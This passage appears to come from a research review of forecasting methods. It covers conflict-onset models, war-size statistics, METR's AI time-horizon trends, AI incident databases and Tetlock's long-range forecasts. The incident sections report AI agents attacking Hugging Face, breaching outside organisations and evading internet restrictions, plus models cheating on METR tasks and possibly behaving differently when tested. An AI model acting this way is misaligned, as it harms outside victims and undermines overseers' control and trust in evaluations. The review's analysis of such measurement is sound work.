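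A high share of correct forecasts, like a low Brier score, may reflect only how rare the event is. The model gets about 90% of the 10,000 cases right, while a rule that never predicts an onset gets 99% right.

A warning that is right 7.5% of the time can be valuable. It identifies months in which the risk is 7.5 times the average, while the risk in months without a warning is about 0.2%. The model issues about 13 warnings for each onset it correctly predicts, so responding to all of them makes sense if the benefit of being ready for one onset is more than 13 times the cost of one response. Sending a diplomat or storing food nearby might meet that condition, but evacuating a city would not, since few people would leave their homes again after several false alarms.

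### Places and dates

Mittermaier and colleagues report that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. This is in large part because of the predictors they use. A country's income, terrain and ethnic make-up may help to explain why it is more dangerous than its neighbour, but they barely change from month to month. Von der Maase adds that even for conditions that change faster, researchers often collect data only once every few years.

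If a model estimates a country's risk of armed conflict breaking out at 1% a month, the risk over five years is about 45%. The country can therefore belong high on a list of places to watch even though the model gives no reason to prepare in any particular month.

Models can also be imprecise about location when they forecast for small areas. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) examines forecasts for the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells, but only seven cells had that many. Its map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. Schincariol's own model, a grid version of ShapeFinder, finds similar patterns of past violence elsewhere and bases its forecasts on what followed them. It picked out eight cells. He chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how much better his model is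 in general.

News reports are more promising for predicting when violence will happen, because their content changes from week to week. ConflictForecast's good results are consistent with this, although the contest doesn't show how much the news contributed compared with the rest of the model. Von der Maase points out that newspapers concentrate on national events, which makes them less useful for forecasting violence in a particular district.

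### When more indicators don't help

Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, found a case where adding more data about a country did not improve a model. They grouped records of violence in Africa into 5,659 chains of connected events and matched each chain with 22 indicators of climate, geography, infrastructure, the economy and population. An algorithm then sorted the chains into three types, which they call major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic and spillover events.

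The types make intuitive sense. Major unrest, for example, tends to spread around densely populated areas with good infrastructure. But knowing a conflict's type did not improve forecasts of its size and sometimes made them worse. Kushwaha and colleagues attribute this to the weak statistical relationship between the indicators and the size of conflicts. Dividing conflicts into types leaves fewer cases of each type to learn from, which can make forecasts worse if conflicts of different types hardly differ in size.

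The paper's title claims more than this result supports. Kushwaha and colleagues studied how large conflicts become and how long they last, whereas a model of onset has to predict where they begin. The researchers also condensed the indicators into three types, which discards details that a model could have used directly.

Some other models leave out weak indicators. Von der Maase's neural network learns only from maps of past violence, and he reports that it beat an earlier VIEWS system that had many more predictors. ShapeFinder, which had the best CRPS in the country-level comparison, also uses only past deaths. Von der Maase suggests that past deaths predict so well partly because they reflect things nobody measures month by month, such as a ceasefire breaking down or a local government losing control.

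Randahl and Vegelius kept the indicators but condensed them into a few summary variables for each subject, and their model came second. Mittermaier and colleagues blame part of the problem on poor data. Some governments misreport figures, and many useful datasets cover only certain regions. They therefore built separate models for six regions, so that each could use local data. These did slightly worse than a single model with the same data, but the researchers have not yet added the local datasets that might make the approach worthwhile.

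Together, these results suggest that a country's general conditions improve forecasts less than the long lists of predictors imply. Such conditions may still help predict the onset of conflict, where past deaths are least informative.

### The size of wars

A model could correctly predict when every war would start and still predict the number of deaths poorly. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused about 16.6 million, roughly 2,100 times as many.

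Statisticians call a distribution *fat-tailed* when extreme cases are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. For larger wars, the fit that Clauset and colleagues report implies that

chance of at least *x* deaths = (7,061 / x)^0.53

given that a war has already reached 7,061 deaths. A tenfold increase in size makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer. About 7% of wars that reach 7,061 deaths would go on to reach a million, and about one in 60 would be as deadly as the Second World War.

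With an exponent this small, the formula has no finite average, so the average death toll of the recorded wars jumps with each new giant war instead of settling as the record grows. Cirillo and Taleb addressed this in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016) by capping a war's death toll at the number of people alive. Their estimated average for the wars of the past 2,000 years was considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars. A historical record is likely to contain too few of the rarest and deadliest wars, so its simple average will usually be too low.

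Clauset and colleagues trace the largest wars to escalation. Using records from 1946 to 2008, they divided the deaths in each year of a conflict by the deaths in the year before. A tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as an equally large decrease. Civil wars tended slightly to calm down once they became very deadly, but wars between states carried a lasting risk of growing further. When they forecast the final size of civil wars still under way in 2008, the range of plausible sizes was enormous.

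Clauset and colleagues compare one war that kills 500,000 people with ten that kill 5,000 each. A model that predicted only the ten smaller wars would predict 91% of the onsets, but those wars account for 9% of the deaths.

Even a perfectly calibrated yes-or-no forecast can mislead someone who wants to prevent deaths. In an example adapted from Hegre and colleagues, one place has a 60% chance of two deaths next month and another has a 1% chance of 120, with no deaths otherwise in either place. Both places have 1.2 expected deaths, but a yes-or-no forecast would make the first look 60 times as dangerous. An aid agency would probably want to prepare for the second, since a local clinic can handle two casualties but not 120.

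Forecasts of the number of AI accidents would have the same weakness if a few accidents caused most of the harm.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

A yes-or-no forecast of armed conflict can be correct but nearly worthless. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government had been fighting Russian-backed separatists in the east of the country since 2014. A model that gave a high chance of conflict deaths in Ukraine in March 2022 would have been right, but only by extrapolating from that smaller war.

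The VIEWS benchmarks for 2022 used data up to October 2021, so their rules largely determined their forecasts for Ukraine. The zero-deaths rule forecast no deaths. The last-value rule projected the October 2021 toll, and the 12-month rule weighted each monthly toll from November 2020 to October 2021 equally. Fighting in eastern Ukraine stayed at a low level throughout that period, so these two rules assigned almost no probability to a month with thousands of deaths. The 20-year rule assigned such a month some probability because it drew on every country's history, but it assigned the same probability for Portugal as for Ukraine.

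The teams made their forecasts for 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, so these can't count as warnings even though they used only earlier data. The published country-level scores are averages over all countries, so they don't show how each model did on Ukraine. The grid part of the contest covered only Africa and the Middle East.

Once the war in Ukraine had gone on for a year or two, past deaths again helped predict future ones. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, more than three times as many as in any other country. A forecast that repeated the previous 12 months' death counts would have predicted that Ukraine would again be among the deadliest places in the world.

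Before the invasion, the American government publicly warned of an attack, based on intelligence and the build-up of Russian troops near the border. The standard VIEWS predictors include neither. Vladimir Putin's intentions were the kind of private information that Gartzke's argument depends on. The American warnings suggest that a rival can sometimes discover part of this information, but a model built on public data from several months earlier could not have done so.

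### The data a conflict model needs

A similar model for AI, built from incident databases or other records, would need data that meet the same requirements. The table lists what conflict researchers have for each one.

| Requirement | What conflict researchers have |
| --- | --- |
| An outcome that people outside the modelling team record by a fixed rule | Deaths recorded by the Uppsala program since 1989, with gaps where reporting is poor |
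| Many comparable units | Nearly 200 countries, or 13,110 grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, observed every month |
| Enough events as well as non-events | Up to about 17,500 cell-months with deaths among the 4.4 million that Mittermaier and colleagues used |
| Predictors that change as quickly as the risk and are available in time | Past deaths and news reports; many economic and political figures change slowly or arrive late |
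| Later cases to hold back for testing | Six past years and one future year in the latest VIEWS contest |
| Causes that stay roughly the same between training and testing | Partly met, since shifts in world politics can make old patterns a poor guide |
| A simple rule to beat | Zero deaths, the last value, or the past 12 months repeated |
| A record of how severe events were, including the worst | Battle deaths for 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, too few to settle how likely the largest are |

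## Capability trends and incident records as data for AI forecasts

AI forecasters have measurements of what successive models can do and collections of reported incidents, but no equivalent of the Uppsala program's long record of battle deaths. They can also run the same model hundreds of times, an option conflict researchers lack. The best-known extrapolations start from the capability measurements.

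### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks provide poor long-term data because they saturate: models reach near-top scores, which no longer distinguish one model from another. On MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to human experts' score of roughly 90%. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Researchers then write a harder test, but as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so forecasters can't combine them into one long trend.

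METR got round this by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task, *t*:

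chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
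| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent takes to do it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

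The horizon is much shorter if the work has to be reliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls to about 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. These figures imply a *k* of about 0.6, a very gentle slope, which means the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The same curve would give the model a 17% chance on a task that takes a person a working month, but METR cannot check that estimate because most of its tasks are far shorter.

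### Extrapolating to a working month

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and found faster growth in recent years, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

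A working month is about 167 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so 16 hours is the furthest point from which anyone can sensibly extrapolate. The number of doublings needed is log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4. METR posted its warning on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos. Counting from that day gives the following dates:

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Time to a working month | Date reached |
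| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 665 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 443 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300 days | March 2027 |

The dates differ by a year only because each trend includes a different amount of the past, so a forecaster has to make the same kind of judgment as when choosing a reference class. The shortest window is the best guide if progress has sped up, but it contains the fewest models. METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and no range for the doubling time since 2024.

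The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, making the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

METR also had to estimate many of the human times. It had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

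The growth rate seems less sensitive to such errors than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same proportion, all the horizons shift together and the growth rate stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date when horizons reach a working month by about 106 days at the fastest pace in the table and 236 days at the slowest.

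ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, long tasks would appear shorter, and growth slower, than they really are.

Successive doublings of an AI time horizon may not be equally hard steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of that easier range during 2024, which may account for part of the fast growth since then. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

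### Beyond 16 hours

METR can't find the task length at which a model starts to fail unless its test set includes tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than the number between 16 hours and a working month. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

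By June 2026 METR could not settle on a single figure. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon is shorter if those runs count as failures and longer if they count as successes. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach a working month in about 11 months from the lowest figure and in under four months from the middle one. The highest figure is already longer than a working month.

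METR responded by writing more tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. Its full title includes the warning that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

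The longer tasks should help, but they change what the series measures, as the January revision did. A forecaster who combines the new figures with the old ones could mistake the effect of the new tasks for a change in the pace of AI progress.

At least one extrapolation of this kind has already proved too low. Researchers measured the horizons of models that answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which reports the same group's later tests, puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra was released in September 2026, so it had already passed the forecast for 2028 and perhaps the one for 2030. The estimate is imprecise because Astra nearly saturated that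 set of tasks too.

Researchers also disagree about what is driving the trend. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the trend. Doubling times could keep shrinking if METR is right, but if the economists are right, growth should slow once budgets stop rising so fast.

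### From capability to effects

Even with a perfect forecast of time horizons, we would not know how AI will affect jobs or safety. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. First, the people it timed were new to the project, so they took longer than an employee who knows it well. Second, nearly all the tasks involve software or related fields. Third, a computer can score every answer, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

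Horizons in other fields can be far shorter. METR (2026) reported in January that they were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes METR's admission that few of the tasks behind its graph punish mistakes or require an agent to make good use of a limited resource. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since models that can't do the clean version of a task are unlikely to manage the messy one. But forecasters do need other evidence to predict performance on messy tasks from performance on clean ones.

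AI companies have begun to publish some. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of real research tasks that its agents completed on their own in 2026:

| Human time needed | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

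Naam uses these figures, and a similar set from Google, to argue that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap because employees know their own work, but it expected the estimates to be at most about ten times as long.

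If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or 15 months at one doubling every 89 days and 33 months at one every 196 days. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

OpenAI's table shows more progress at lower success rates. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could handle at the March success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. According to a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that the comparison would be misleading if staff had changed what they gave the agents to do. If staff handed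 over harder tasks as the models improved, the figures understate progress.

AI's effects outside AI companies are even harder to infer from test scores. One reason is that people need time to fit AI into their work, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. An AI model with extensive knowledge of biology is a hazard, although it may also help to develop medicines. The event would be the release of a biological weapon, and the consequence would be the deaths it caused. Time horizons and benchmarks can measure only the hazard. Forecasters need other data to estimate the chance of an event and the size of its consequences, and the obvious source is records of past incidents.

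### Incident databases

The two large public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, most of them news articles. Its editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or one they already have, and they include alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to scan the world's news, group articles about the same event and classify them. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly have led to harm.

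These records resemble conflict data in that people outside the AI companies compile them by published rules. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. But such a total combines three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If the use of AI doubled in the same year and journalists remained as likely to report each incident, then incidents per use fell by 22%. If journalists became 50% more likely to report each one, incidents per use fell by 48%. Researchers can't use the database to distinguish these cases from one in which AI became more dangerous, because it records neither how often people use AI nor unreported incidents. Conflict researchers also miss events, but the number of countries hardly changes from year to year, so they can at least calculate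 rates per country.

A forecaster could predict quite well how many AI incidents a database will record next year by extending the trend. The question is easy to resolve, and last year's growth provides a simple baseline to beat. A good score would show that she understood how the database's editors and the press affect the count, but not that she could forecast the danger from AI.

News reports can also get the facts of an incident wrong. The Russian article on OpenAI's agents attributes a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to Hugging Face's own agents. OpenAI had found that the agents were probably its own. Software that relied on that article would record the wrong developer.

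### The incidents of 2026

That attack was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents acted against outside organisations without authorisation. METR investigated the attack and published its findings in August. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure of three similar cases, and the Press Trust of India reported a smaller breach of limits at OpenAI.

| Case | When it happened | What was counted | When it became public |
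| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part | 16 July; the number of agents on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breached outside organisations during tests | From April | Three organisations | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent evaded internet restrictions in training | 20 September | One agent | By 25 September |

The measured size of the problem depends on the unit we count. The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one incident, one victim or about 700 misbehaving agents. Conflict researchers settled a similar question by counting deaths, but AI incidents have no common measure of harm.

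The delays will tend to make recent months look safer than they were, which can distort a trend fitted to the counts. A count at the end of June would have missed all of Anthropic's cases, some of which dated back to April. Most of these cases came from tests or training inside the companies, where outsiders cannot notice them unless a victim does. The count could also rise because companies search their records more carefully.

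There are also very few cases. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September, which with the Hugging Face attack makes five attacks in a year. If such attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, five in a year would be consistent with a true average of 1.6 to 11.7 a year. The real uncertainty is larger because Anthropic's first three cases shared a cause, faulty set-ups in its evaluations. Conflict models are fitted to thousands of months with fighting, but a model fitted to only five attacks could not distinguish a rising risk from a chance cluster.

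### Running the same model many times

A tester can give an AI model the same task repeatedly and count how often it misbehaves, whereas conflict researchers observe each country in each month only once. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent.

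Runs of the same model on the same task are often not independent. GPT-5, for example, either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Misbehaviour may cluster in the same way, occurring repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. Suppose, for illustration, that the 122 runs came from about a dozen scenarios with ten runs each, and that results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3. They would carry about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the interval would widen to between 3% and 22%. Adding scenarios would narrow the interval faster than adding runs of the same scenarios.

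Repeated runs are least informative about rare events. If a model behaves well in all of 122 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 2.4%. A rate of one in 100,000 would almost certainly produce no cases in a test of that size, but would produce about ten a day in a service that handled a million runs daily. Testers would need some 300,000 runs without misbehaviour to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. METR's evaluations take about 1,000 runs, which staff usually need at least a week or two to carry out and check.

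A rate measured in tests also depends on which tasks the testers chose. If a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of ordinary tasks and 20% of tasks that offer a shortcut, a test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 10.5%. If only one in 20 everyday tasks offered a shortcut, the rate in everyday use would be just under 2%. Tests can also understate the rate, for example if customers give the model longer tasks or wider access than the testers did. The rates may also differ because developers add safeguards before release, or because the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

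If companies published what people use their agents for, testers could reweight their results to match that mix of tasks, as pollsters reweight a sample to match the electorate. The results would still leave out situations that nobody thought to test.

Forecasting how the next model will behave is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated time horizon of the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. A more capable model may find ways to overstep its limits that its predecessor could not, or its developer may have trained it not to. The old model's rate can't show which change will be larger. If the developer acts on a worrying test result, that response also makes the old rate a less reliable guide to the next model.

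Testers could use each new release as an out-of-sample test of how well these rates carry over. Before a model comes out, they would publish a forecast, based on earlier models, of how often it will misbehave on a fixed set of scenarios. After the release, they would check whether the forecast was more accurate than a prediction of no change. They would keep the scenarios secret so that developers could not train on them. Companies release models often enough that these forecasts would form a track record within a few years.

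## Geopolitical forecasts scored after 10 and 25 years

Tournament questions usually close within months, but many important questions about AI concern events ten or more years away. Tetlock and colleagues published a rare scored test of forecasts that far ahead. Alongside the shorter-range questions in his first study of experts, Tetlock asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022.

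Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second specialised in nuclear weapons or their spread. Nine of the second group had written about secession, civil wars or border disputes. Most participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, or roughly a minute per forecast.

Both groups estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also estimated how likely certain countries were to lose territory to a secessionist movement or have their borders redrawn. Either change counted only if at least one other state recognised it.

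The researchers put a country on the nuclear list if it had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly develop a bomb. For borders, they chose places where an attentive newspaper reader could imagine a serious dispute or a separatist movement. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 9 of the 40 border questions (23%), about twice the rate for the nuclear questions (5 of 42, or 12%).

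### The scores

The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules: predicting no change, and giving every question the true base rate for its subject and time span. The second rule had an unfair advantage because nobody could have known those base rates in 1988 or 1997. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Subject and time span | No change | Base rate | Specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
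| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three time spans, nuclear specialists had an average score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). Border specialists averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the 0.092 of the others, but chance could explain that gap. Both specialists and generalists beat the base-rate rule on borders, even 25 years ahead.

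Each extra year added about 0.005 to the error on borders and 0.002 to the error on nuclear status, so error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders (the range is 1.8 to 3.7 because both figures are rounded). The base-rate rule's error rose by 0.08 on both subjects between 5 and 25 years, so the faster growth on borders isn't just a result of border changes becoming more common over longer periods.

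*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) separately measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-event. Guessing scores 0.5. Between 5 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

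Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to choose the closest one, so someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons had to answer 0%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it distorts the logarithmic score. If an event happens, a forecast of zero, counted as 1%, gets a penalty of 4.61, compared with 3.22 for a forecast of 4%.

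### Three new nuclear powers

The nuclear results depend on very few events. Of the five yes answers, India accounted for one, because it was only on the 1988 list, and Pakistan and North Korea accounted for two each. Pakistan held its 1998 tests in the weeks after India's, so the three countries arguably represent two episodes. In their significance test, the researchers treated 126 combinations of country, survey year and time span as separate cases. The answer was yes in only ten of them, and five of those were about Pakistan.

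Some of the figures rest on much less evidence than they appear to. Tetlock and Karvetski write in their reply that a government acting whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases of proliferation, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But only one of the 42 questions, the one about Pakistan in 1997, resolved yes within five years. Eleven specialists answered it, so the 82% means that nine of them gave a probability of at least 30%.

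The average 25-year forecasts show more clearly what the specialists did well:

| Country | Specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

The generalists identified the countries of concern but barely distinguished Iraq from Pakistan. Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that non-specialists overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. That fits their higher forecasts for Saudi Arabia and Japan but not their lower ones for the three countries that succeeded. Etel Solingen, another commentator, proposes that generalists focused mainly on which states faced threats and had the means to respond, and overlooked the domestic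 politics and sanctions that held some of them back. This explains the high forecasts better than Poast's suggestion does, but it doesn't fully explain the low ones.

The third commentator, Daniel Treisman, explains why expertise helped on one subject and not the other. He argues that expertise adds most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A bomb requires particular materials and facilities, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might reproduce much of the nuclear specialists' judgment:

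- Does the state have an active weapons programme?
- Does it think its existence is threatened?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help make it stop?

Answering yes to the checklist's first two questions and no to the next two would indicate high risk. Nobody has yet tested whether generalists using this checklist would forecast as well as specialists.

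Tetlock and colleagues concede that they picked slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, which limits the result to subjects of that kind. But this choice doesn't explain why specialists beat generalists who answered the same questions.

### If history had gone differently

To see how far the scores depended on luck, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if certain events had gone the other way. When they supposed that Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb after 2008, the specialists' lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because the specialists had given Iran a higher probability of getting one than the other forecasters had. When they supposed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired one too, the lead fell to 0.36.

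On nuclear war, however, the specialists in 1997 gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on both measures used, where lower is better. Their average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others, and their logarithmic score would have been 3.21, against 2.63.

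A group that gives a catastrophe a low probability will score better than a more worried group every year until the catastrophe happens. The specialists were the less worried group in this case, but Karger and colleagues found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about AI. Decades without an AI catastrophe would therefore improve the superforecasters' scores relative to the specialists', even if the risk had been as high as the specialists thought.

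Track records also can't help us choose between forecasts that are nearly the same. The nuclear specialists and the others gave almost the same chance of nuclear use within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate by 2022 would hardly change anyone's estimate.

### How risk adds up over time

A forecaster who gives probabilities for several time spans has to make them consistent. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

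1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

The term (1 − f)ᵀ is the probability that the event does not happen in any of the T periods. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war means a 22% risk over 25 years and a 63.4% risk over a century.

People often take shortcuts when converting an annual risk into the risk over a longer period. Some add up the annual risks, so a 1% annual risk of nuclear war becomes a certainty within a century. Adding is nearly accurate over short periods (5% instead of 4.9% over five years) but very inaccurate over long ones. Others treat the annual risk as the risk for the whole period, so the risk over a century stays at 1%.

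Tetlock and colleagues tested whether their forecasters' long-range answers were closer to compounding the five-year risk or to adding it up. They used each person's five-year forecast to calculate 10- and 25-year forecasts by both methods, then compared these with the person's actual answers. Someone who gives 20% for five years should, by compounding, give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, whereas adding would give 40% and 100%. On average, the answers were eight percentage points from the compounded forecasts and ten from the added ones.

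When people's first forecast was 10% or more, their forecasts for longer periods were usually lower than the formula's. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, and the researchers suggest that the others stayed too near their first answer. But forecasters can have a good reason to go lower, because the formula assumes that they know the risk. Suppose someone gives Iran a 20% chance of getting a bomb within five years because she thinks its leaders are equally likely to want one or not. If they do, the chance is 40% in each five-year period, and if they don't, it is zero. Her 25-year forecast should then be 46%, well below the formula's 67%, because each period without a bomb makes it more likely that the leaders never wanted one.

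Forecasters of AI risk face this uncertainty too, and the risk is unlikely to stay constant while AI systems and their safeguards keep changing. Extrapolating one year's estimate over 50 years would produce a number that looks precise but that little evidence would support.

### Other long-range forecasts

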